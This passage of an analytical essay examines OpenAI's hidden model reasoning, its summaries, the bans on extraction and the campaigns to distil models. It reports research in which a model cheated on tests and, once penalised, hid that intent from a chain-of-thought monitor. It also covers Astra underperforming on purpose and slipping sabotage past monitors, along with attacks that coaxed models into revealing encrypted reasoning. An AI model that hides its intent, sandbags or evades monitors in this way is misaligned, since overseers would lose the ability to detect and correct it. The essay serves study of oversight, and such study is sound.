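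Studies that ask models to explain their answers could help separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of hiding the chain of thought. These studies don't need the raw chain of thought, so they were still possible with o1, but the warnings made them riskier. If researchers kept asking other closed models for explanations but stopped asking o1, the warnings would be the likely cause. Checking this would require counting such studies and allowing for o1's higher price, and no such count seems to exist.

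On current evidence, hiding the reasoning changed published research much more than the warnings did. It ruled out some types of study on o1 for everyone without special access, whether or not the warnings worried them. The warnings probably had their largest effect on independent red-teamers like Figueroa, who worked from ordinary accounts and had no agreement to protect them. They are also the least likely to explain their choices in a paper's methods section.

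Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear of a lawsuit. Asking researchers the same question about o1 would give better evidence of the warnings' effect, but nobody appears to have done so.

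## What OpenAI later let users see

OpenAI began to show users more of its models' reasoning in February 2025, five months after the first warnings. It made the summaries in ChatGPT more detailed, gave developers summaries too, and released two models whose raw chains of thought anyone can read. None of these changes gave users permission to extract reasoning that stayed hidden.

| Date | Change | Who gained | Could they see raw text? | Could they ask for hidden text? | Did warnings stop? |
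|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Fuller summaries for o3-mini | Free and paying ChatGPT users | No | No known change | OpenAI announced no end to them |
| 16 April 2025 | Summaries in the API | Developers who passed an identity check | No | No known change | No: Azure customers received notices that September |
| 21 May 2025 | Encrypted reasoning that software can send back | Developers whose data OpenAI does not store | No | No known change | No, as above |
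| 5 August 2025 | Two gpt-oss open-weight models | Anyone able to run them | Yes | Nothing is hidden | Someone running a private copy has no account to lose |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2, with optional summaries | API developers | No | OpenAI bans extraction | No sign that they have |

The last column is the least certain, because OpenAI has not published when, or whether, it stopped sending emails like those of September 2024.

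### Fuller summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and made it available on ChatGPT's free plan. DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier, and its free chatbot displayed the model's whole raw chain of thought, including its mistakes. ChatGPT showed users only an outline of o3-mini's reasoning.

OpenAI's leaders answered questions on Reddit that day. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, wrote that OpenAI would soon show much more. He had not decided whether to show everything, because heavy users wanted it but competitors could use it for distillation, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, credited DeepSeek's R1 with changing the company's thinking, so DeepSeek's example probably hastened the change.

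OpenAI released the new summaries on 6 February. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that free and paying users got them in o3-mini, and that paying users also got them in o3-mini-high, a slower version that reasons in more detail. OpenAI did not announce them for o1.

A spokesperson said o3-mini could still "think freely" and would then review its raw chain of thought, remove unsafe content and simplify complex ideas. This step also let people who don't use English read the reasoning in their own language. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces a post by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who told users "These aren't the raw CoTs" (chains of thought) but called the change a big step closer.

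Removing unsafe content fits one of OpenAI's original reasons for hiding the text. Simplifying the text is harder to justify on safety grounds, and it can remove the details a careful reader most wants. For example, a simplified account of o1's work on the cipher puzzle could easily leave out the miscount, and a reader would think the method had worked the first time.

Some users noticed the difference immediately. One asked OpenAI for the full chain of thought, and another called the new text "still a summary and not real CoT", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Brown's post covered what would happen to users who tried to extract the rest.

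### Summaries for developers

Developers got no summaries with o1 and waited longer for them. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini and made reasoning summaries available through its Responses API, which had opened the month before. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) described the summaries as similar to those in ChatGPT. OpenAI charged nothing extra for them and recommended them for debugging and auditing, which partly addressed Willison's complaint that he could not tell how a prompt had led to a result.

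Developers had to prove their identity to get the summaries. OpenAI said in its launch post that some organisations would need verification to use the models, but did not say that summaries required it. A developer who requested a summary received the error "Your organization must be verified to generate reasoning summaries" and posted it in the forum thread *Announcement* (2025).

By late 2026, the identity check described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* required an original, physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person could verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI would not manually override a failed check or explain the decision further, but applicants who failed kept their existing access. In the forum thread *Reasoning no longer available in API responses?*, one developer called the stored documents "personal information waiting for security breach".

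OpenAI says the check is for safe deployment, which is puzzling if it has already removed unsafe content from the summaries. A more convincing explanation is that limiting each person to one organisation makes it harder to collect summaries through many accounts. If this inference is right, OpenAI saw commercial value even in the filtered text.

Verified developers did not always receive the reasoning summaries they requested. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported 12 empty summaries in a single o3 response in August 2025. He wanted to use the summaries to show his customers, some of whom were sceptical of AI, what his product had done and why. An OpenAI employee replied that omissions were known and expected, particularly when a request gave the model tools to use. OpenAI had improved the system for GPT-5, but according to a later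 reply, GPT-5.2 still sometimes returned no summary. On Azure, Microsoft required developers to apply separately for o4-mini's summaries.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written after o3's release, points out that outsiders had no tools for testing how faithful a summary was to the full chain of thought. It proposes several levels of access: full reasoning for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators. OpenAI requires users to pass an identity check to see summaries, but passing it does not give them any of those higher levels of access.

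Official summaries may even have made things worse for people who wanted to question a model about its thinking. An apparent Microsoft employee later cited the summaries when telling an Azure customer that phrases such as "think step by step" were unnecessary.

### Encrypted reasoning

A travel company's assistant might have to check the weather before recommending a trip. The model reasons about the request, calls the company's software to get a forecast, and stops. If its reasoning is lost at that point, it has to work out its plan again when the forecast arrives.

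OpenAI can keep the reasoning on its servers in the meantime, except for customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which it does not store their data. From 21 May 2025, these customers could receive the reasoning in encrypted form. The travel company's software keeps the encrypted reasoning and returns it with the forecast, and the model continues from where it stopped.

OpenAI justified the feature on the grounds of privacy, better answers and lower costs, and did not present it as a step towards openness. The travel company can keep a complete copy of the reasoning it has paid for, but it cannot read the copy because it is encrypted. If the assistant recommends a beach holiday during a storm, the company cannot use the copy to find out why.

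OpenAI later used the method more. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, can reuse its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In its current developer guide, OpenAI says this "does not expose the model's raw reasoning". The API now encrypts reasoning by default when OpenAI is not storing the response, and it discards returned reasoning in some cases, partly to guard against distillation.

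### Raw reasoning in gpt-oss

OpenAI made its largest change to what users could see on 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Altman had said during the Reddit session in January that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research.

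Anyone who runs the gpt-oss models can read their full chains of thought, as with DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have. OpenAI released the models under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify them and sell products built on them.

OpenAI's closed models still did not show users their raw reasoning. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer asked why OpenAI's API reference had a field for raw reasoning text when its reasoning models returned only summaries. The answer was that the field was for gpt-oss and that OpenAI's closed models left it empty.

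OpenAI advised developers not to show gpt-oss's raw reasoning directly to their users, because it might contain invented or harmful material. So the company still believed that raw reasoning needed a filter, but it left the filtering to whoever ran the model.

The release also helps to separate OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks, yet o4-mini's raw reasoning remained hidden. If OpenAI had mainly worried that people would read something unpleasant, that worry should have applied to both models. Competition better explains the difference, since OpenAI sold o4-mini. But releasing gpt-oss-120b's weights also meant releasing its reasoning, because anyone who runs a model can read everything it writes.

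### The position for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, API developers pay for raw reasoning tokens and can see how many were used but can't read them, as with o1. They can now request a summary of the reasoning, though OpenAI may require verification first.

The guide's sample summary is for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is 74 words long, and the answer is six. It describes the question as straightforward, mentions possibly adding "just a hint" of Paris's charm, and includes a decision to be brief. A developer could not tell from the summary whether the raw text contained the same thoughts.

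Willison, who had objected to o1's secrecy on launch day, now displays OpenAI's summaries in his command-line tool. His 2026 update shows them by default and lets users switch them off. But developers lost other information with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, because it does not provide log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token.

The guide's sample prompts for GPT-6.2 Astra still include the request to "supply your reasoning" that a developer copied in 2024, shortly before losing access to the API. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider every request for reasoning an extraction attempt, though perhaps nobody has revised the example. A developer could not safely rely on the example, since the current Usage Policies don't define when a request becomes extraction.

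In June 2026, OpenAI made some blocks easier to investigate by introducing a dashboard that shows developers which requests it has blocked. The dashboard uses the safety identifiers that developers attach for individual users. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the dashboard covers blocks for asking about reasoning.

### Testing the monitoring reason

OpenAI's first argument in 2024 was that it needed to leave the chain of thought untrained in order to monitor it. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment testing what happens when a developer trains the chain of thought anyway.

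OpenAI researchers studied a reasoning model during training on programming tasks, where it earned rewards for making automated tests pass. The model found two general ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, or making the tests skip themselves. The researchers used GPT-4o as a monitor. It caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

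The raw text was often frank. In one chain, the model wrote that the tests checked only one function and described writing the rest properly as "Many details. Hard." Because the model wrote down its reason, a monitor reading the chain would not have to infer from the finished code whether a shortcut was deliberate.

In a second stage, the researchers penalised the model whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The penalty prevented some cheating, but most continued. The model stopped writing about its intentions, and the monitor then missed nearly all of the remaining cheating. One chain from the penalised model looks like ordinary debugging, except for a few words near the end about adapting the test to the code's behaviour.

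The experiment covers one kind of task, but it strongly supports OpenAI's decision not to train the reasoning to look good. It does not on its own support hiding the reasoning, because the penalty would have done the same damage whether or not the public could read the text. Baker and colleagues also described how a separate model could summarise or clean the reasoning, which would give users acceptable text without penalising the original. OpenAI's summaries work in much the same way.

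The gpt-oss release partly tests whether displaying reasoning publicly creates pressure to tidy it through training. OpenAI published both models' raw reasoning and wrote that it had not directly supervised it, so a company can display reasoning without first training it to be presentable. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because many people use gpt-oss through another company's product and complain to that company, while complaints about an offensive chain of thought in ChatGPT would go to OpenAI.

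Hiding the reasoning has not been enough to keep it easy to monitor. In a March 2026 study of whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI still found the reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could change if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they knew they were being watched. On 3 September, the company reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

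One test measured how often a model could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures showing that, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't keep incriminating thoughts out of it either. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, in another test, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

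OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. However, when OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concluded that the danger might largely be limited to misbehaviour that requires little written reasoning.

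*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion with an analogy. Someone planning a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as the entries are things like train times. Similarly, a model could work out the innocent parts of a harmful plan in writing and leave out the purpose. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the forbidden activity in that test was the written work itself.

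These results do not show that Astra usually evades monitoring. OpenAI notes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI added that the monitors used in practice, which read both reasoning and actions, still work reliably. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports that this kind of monitoring also became significantly less effective at most output lengths. Korbak may still be right if such monitoring was highly effective before the decline. No comparable results for GPT-6.2 are known.

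The cause of the decline matters for the argument about secrecy. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out training pressure on the chain of thought and changes in the model's design. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives a reason to doubt that this is the full explanation, which is that the drop was larger than the earlier trend would predict. It mentions Astra's limited use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more processing before it writes anything, though OpenAI considers the effect small. It also suggests that training data may now contain many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

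None of these explanations involves customers reading raw reasoning. The one about training data could be used to argue for secrecy, since people would post raw chains online and later models might learn from them. But OpenAI has already disclosed in its own papers, which anyone, including a future model, can read, that it reads the chain of thought. There is no version of Astra with public reasoning to compare against, so secrecy may have prevented a steeper decline, but OpenAI has not published evidence that it did.

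Outsiders can do little to settle the question. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without writing any reasoning, and found a large improvement over earlier GPT models. The Institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on the public model because OpenAI does not let customers turn off Astra's reasoning.

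## How the ban on extracting reasoning was kept and strengthened

While OpenAI was showing users more of its models' reasoning, it was also making the rest harder to extract. By late 2026 it had introduced technical barriers, banned thousands of accounts and added a rule against extraction to its Usage Policies. In its September 2024 emails, OpenAI had accused people of circumventing safeguards. Two years later its main argument was about distillation, which it described as a danger to public safety, national security and its business.

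### From safeguards to distillation

OpenAI began complaining publicly about distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It said companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reports that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI was looking into, though the statement did not name it.

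The suspicion went back to autumn 2024, when Microsoft's security team noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The two companies blocked the accounts. The first warning emails went out around the same time, so OpenAI may already have had a particular competitor in mind. The connection is loose, though, because the people who reported emails were using ChatGPT. The API also returned none of o1's reasoning, so anyone collecting data through it would mostly have got ordinary answers.

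Distillation is a standard technique, and Engadget notes that OpenAI lets business customers distil its models on its own platform. OpenAI does forbid using the output to train competing models. The article's headline alludes to the common retort that OpenAI trained its own models on other people's work without asking. That makes OpenAI's complaint less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether copied models are dangerous.

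On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, using new, disguised methods and third-party services that concealed where accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The law and policy forum Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed the methods to DeepSeek employees. OpenAI also told the committee that it trains its models not to reveal their reasoning traces. It presented the refusals, which o1 users had met without explanation, as a defence against a foreign competitor.

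Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It wrote that Moonshot, which accounted for 3.4 million of the exchanges, had at a later stage tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. This supports OpenAI's claim that competitors want the reasoning itself. But Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, whose targets it listed as coding and tool use. Much of the distillation that worries these companies relies on ordinary answers, which hiding the reasoning does not protect.

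The safety argument is that copying a model's abilities does not copy its safeguards. A model may refuse to help someone attack a hospital's network, while a second model trained on its outputs may have the skill without the refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, makes this case and describes chains of thought as a prime target. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, but not that the system depended on anything DeepSeek took from an American company.

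The safety argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's rule is broader than that argument supports. In its 2026 Usage Policies, OpenAI prohibits using its outputs to train any model intended as a substitute for its own. A competitor that trained such a model with all of OpenAI's safeguards would still break the rule, even though it would threaten only OpenAI's sales. Competitive advantage, one of OpenAI's original reasons for secrecy, probably still matters a good deal.

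### The campaign of July 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted what it called a relevant extraction pattern, and that OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing encrypted reasoning as readable text, without breaking the encryption.

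The 16,000 requests give an idea of how much effort the operators made, but not of how much reasoning they got. OpenAI is not known to have published how many of the requests succeeded.

The 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, or about four each. A curious subscriber might send that many in ten minutes, so a system that punished accounts for repeated flags could have missed most of the participants. To catch campaigns like this one, OpenAI has to look for connections between accounts, and warning an individual who typed a suspicious phrase does little to help.

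OpenAI also reported about 15,000 suspicious users, but sources differ on what that number means. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, says the activity had reached that level by 28 July. The Hacker News says further investigation found related prompts from that many users. Johnson's account would mean that the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days, while The Hacker News's would mean that OpenAI found older or looser matches once it knew what to look for. Johnson also reports that OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected, so the 15,000 may include people who had nothing to do with the campaign.

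OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson of CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic had given somewhat more detail in February, when it said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The two accusations are consistent, which gives them some support. But both companies compete with Moonshot, and American developers share information about suspected distillers, so OpenAI may not have reached its conclusion independently.

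In August, researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and a third organisation reported a similar flaw to OpenAI. They found it in Claude and Google's Gemini as well as in GPT models. The flaw could expose private data, as well as hazardous information in the reasoning when the model's visible answer had refused a harmful request. In 2024, OpenAI had given the possibility of such "unaligned" reasoning as a reason for secrecy. The researchers' findings support that reason better than anything in the launch post, since they had no interest in protecting OpenAI's business.

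The August study also illustrates the problem with banning extraction outright. The researchers could hardly have demonstrated the flaw without extracting a model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI prohibits circumventing its safeguards and unsolicited safety testing. Neither The Hacker News nor Johnson mentions whether the researchers had permission or whether any company penalised them.

OpenAI banned the fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and added checks that hold back output if it might expose reasoning. It also fixed a flaw that could have let someone who had obtained another user's encrypted reasoning recover the contents. This fix protects customers as well as OpenAI, because a chain of thought often repeats what the user typed and might contain a patient's symptoms or the details of a contract.

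### What a rival gains from exact reasoning

OpenAI published its best evidence for keeping the reasoning secret on 20 November 2026, the day its new Usage Policies took effect. An internal experiment examined how much more a competitor could learn from the raw text than from the summaries OpenAI already shows users, a question the company had left open since 2024. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results in detail.

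OpenAI had an Astra-class model carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of the same "student" model on records of that work. One copy received summaries of the reasoning and the other received the exact reasoning. After a light round of reinforcement learning for both, OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs used in browsers.

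These are the scores when each student could use the largest amount of reasoning, about 520,000 tokens on a weighted count.

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
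| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

The exact reasoning helped by a fair amount in all four comparisons. Although the records came from authorised, defensive work, the student model trained on all the reasoning also became better at exploiting software. OpenAI concluded that large quantities of exact reasoning can pass on skills useful well beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the reasoning limits this transfer.

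Other results from the experiment support OpenAI's position less well. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the student trained on exact reasoning, 18.0% against 13.6%, when both were limited to about 16,000 tokens. Perhaps the second student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Reinforcement learning also made more difference than the choice of training text. It raised the summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points, whereas exact reasoning added at most 12. After reinforcement learning, a rival with only summaries would have had roughly three-quarters of the exact-reasoning student's score on ExploitBench and four-fifths on SEC-bench Pro.

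*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. The two findings are partly compatible, because the gap between OpenAI's own student models also narrowed on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, however, it grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. Hiding the reasoning seems to put competitors at some disadvantage, at least in cybersecurity, but it is more likely to slow them down than to stop them.

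The experiment involved one kind of student model and two tests in a single field, and OpenAI says it is continuing with other students and training methods. The reported scores don't include the student's performance before it was trained on any of the records, so they don't show how much it learned in total from either kind of text. They also don't show how many chains of thought a competitor would need. The Frontier Model Forum's brief notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect, and OpenAI's conclusion concerns large quantities, so the evidence applies mainly to bulk collection.

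### How well the new defences work

OpenAI uses past successful attacks to train its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs. The output check covers the values a model passes to outside tools as well as its replies, since reasoning could leak through either. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also ties encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it and stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

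OpenAI tested these measures by using six AI models as attackers. The models could change tactics based on the target's responses and had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives the average success rates.

| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
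| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If all 16,000 requests in July's two-day peak had succeeded at the old rate for earlier reasoning, the operators would have got about 8,640 chains of thought, compared with 32 at the new rate. These figures only illustrate scale, because an attack in the test may have involved several requests and the real operators may have been better or worse than OpenAI's attackers. But a drop this large would mean that anyone who needs a large collection would have to make far more requests.

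The comparison cannot show whether the difference came from GPT-6.2 Astra being a newer model, from its newer safeguards, or both. OpenAI has also begun adding some of the improved defences to GPT-6 Astra. The average over six attackers hides how the best of them did, which matters most if a competitor can copy the best method. OpenAI also made the measurements itself, against attackers it chose, and they don't rule out a method that none of the six thought of. The July campaign seems to have got as far as it did by using such a method.

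The 54% is surprising because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, more than a month after it said it had fully disrupted the campaign. With the model's launch safeguards, attackers in the test could still extract earlier reasoning more often than not. OpenAI may have developed some of those attacks only later, but "fully disrupted" evidently referred to one group of operators, not the weakness in general.

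OpenAI's paper does not report how many harmless requests the new system blocks, according to 日本時事新聞. This is the largest omission, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on both rows of the table, so the success rates cannot be judged properly without the false positive rate. The omission is disappointing after two years of complaints from customers whose prompts OpenAI had rejected, particularly since the company evidently could have measured the rate. It trained the models to keep answering ordinary requests for explanations, and could have reported how often they did.

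Developers also face some problems that don't result from mistakes. If their software edits an earlier part of a conversation, for example by replacing old messages with a summary or shortening a tool's output, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and may make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own function for compressing long conversations. Many applications trim their histories to save money, so the change is awkward for developers who have never tried to extract reasoning.

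### Bans by the thousand

OpenAI also traces links between accounts and bans whole groups at once. It now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose considerably over the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI carried by webindia123. In 2024, OpenAI never said how many people it had warned.

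These figures cover distillation in general, so they don't show how many of the accounts had tried to extract hidden reasoning. They also count accounts, not people. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one as it was banned. A single operator of that size could make up a whole week of OpenAI's bans, and the next week's bans might include the same operator's replacements. A rising total could mean that OpenAI was catching a larger share of distillers, that there were more of them, or that they were opening accounts faster.

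OpenAI has not published how many of the bans were wrong or how many users successfully appealed. Even an accurate system could wrongly ban many users. If, hypothetically, OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% of them were innocent, 200 customers would wrongly lose access. Proxy networks make mistakes more likely because, according to Anthropic, they mix distillation with unrelated requests from ordinary customers, who may not know whose account they are using.

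Judging accounts as a group is still fairer than judging them by a phrase. Anthropic's report gives an example of a distiller's prompt, which asks for an expert data analysis backed by transparent reasoning. Any company might send such a prompt, and Anthropic says it becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. OpenAI sent the September 2024 emails because of what people had typed in one or a few conversations. Based on Anthropic's description of distillation, that is the kind of evidence least able to identify a distiller.

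OpenAI has extended its enforcement to companies that resell access to its models. From 20 November 2026, a service needs OpenAI's approval to let third parties use the models directly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must investigate suspected misuse and make their enforcement consistent across their platforms. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval on that basis. The rule makes sense as a response to proxy networks, but it also means more users will face penalties from a company other than OpenAI, as Azure customers already had.

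Researchers still get no general exemption. The restrictions in the Usage Policies also apply when somebody later uses an evaluation's outputs to train a competing model, even if the person who ran the evaluation had no part in the training. A university that publishes 10,000 model answers so that others can check its results cannot control who downloads them, and OpenAI does not explain in the policies whether the university would be at fault.

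OpenAI began its enforcement by warning users by email that they could lose access to one model, but it wants the government to go further. In the November paper, it supported tighter export controls on chips and legislation that would let the United States identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract American models' capabilities.

### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's two main American competitors have similar rules. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit reverse engineering its services and using them to train competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibit attempts to extract or replicate any component of the service. Both companies also encrypt reasoning that passes through developers' software, which is why the August study could test all three. Google reported in February 2026 that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to coerce Gemini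 into revealing its reasoning, according to TechInformed. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about the drawbacks. It put its rate of wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%, and acknowledged that it charges for blocked requests and had asked some developers to change their software, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

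### Customers who want to check their agents

Some paying customers want the raw reasoning for the same purpose as OpenAI, to monitor the model. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for these tokens and need them to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. He accepts that a chain of thought is not fully reliable, but says it is often the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If users can't see it, an agent may delete a company's files before anyone notices a problem.

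OpenAI is badly placed to dispute this. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought as a core goal of the company's research. In OpenAI's own 2025 experiment, a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. A company running an agent through the API is closer to seeing only the actions. OpenAI sometimes supplies summaries of the reasoning as well, but it has not shown how much they help a monitor catch cheating.

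The claim about payment is weaker because OpenAI tells developers in advance that they will pay for tokens they cannot read, and a customer who dislikes this can use an open-weight model. The November measures blocked leaks of text that OpenAI had never agreed to show. A company that relied on official summaries could see as much afterwards as before, so the claim that the measures took visibility away from honest customers is also not quite right.

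The need for supervision is harder to dismiss, because an agent's mistakes can harm the customer and third parties, who did not choose the model. Preventing distillation is a weak reason to withhold every chain, since a distiller needs an enormous number of them from many tasks, whereas a hospital that wants to know why its agent changed a prescription needs one. OpenAI could release a limited number of individual chains to verified businesses after an incident. It could also run a monitor that reads the hidden reasoning and alerts the customer when the agent departs from its instructions, which would disclose very little text. Both would cost money, and a limited release could be abused, since distillers already spread their requests across thousands of accounts. But the identity check that OpenAI requires for summaries would make such abuse considerably harder.

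### Whether hidden reasoning is a trade secret

OpenAI's contracts bind only people who have accepted them. Trade-secret law could also apply to others, such as a company that buys extracted reasoning from someone else. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

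A large collection of OpenAI's raw reasoning would have a fair chance of meeting both conditions. The experiment with the two students is evidence of value, since the exact text produced a better model than the summaries did. Encryption, classifiers and account bans are evidence of reasonable measures. OpenAI may therefore have a further motive for enforcing its rules even against minor offenders, because tolerating extraction would weaken its claim to secrecy. OpenAI is not known to have given this as a reason for the warnings.

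But a single chain of thought may have no value to a competitor and contain only general knowledge, such as the steps for converting a meeting time from Lisbon to Berlin. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could amount to misappropriating the database they came from, even though anyone could look up individual quotes on a public website. By the same logic, OpenAI might have a claim against someone who collected its models' reasoning in bulk, but no claim worth bringing against someone who saw a paragraph of it.

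OpenAI would also have to show that the person used improper means. The Act lists theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, among others, but it expressly says that reverse engineering is not improper. An operator who opened thousands of accounts under false names has plainly misrepresented their identity. A customer who used a real account and coaxed the reasoning out of the model could argue that this was reverse engineering, which OpenAI's terms forbid but the statute allows. The law is unsettled on whether a prohibition in standard terms of use can turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation.

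OpenAI is not known to have filed a trade-secret lawsuit over extracted reasoning, so these questions remain untested. Suing a developer in Beijing would be slow and might force OpenAI to reveal to the court and opposing lawyers how it detects extraction. Banning an account takes seconds and doesn't require OpenAI to prove that the text was secret.
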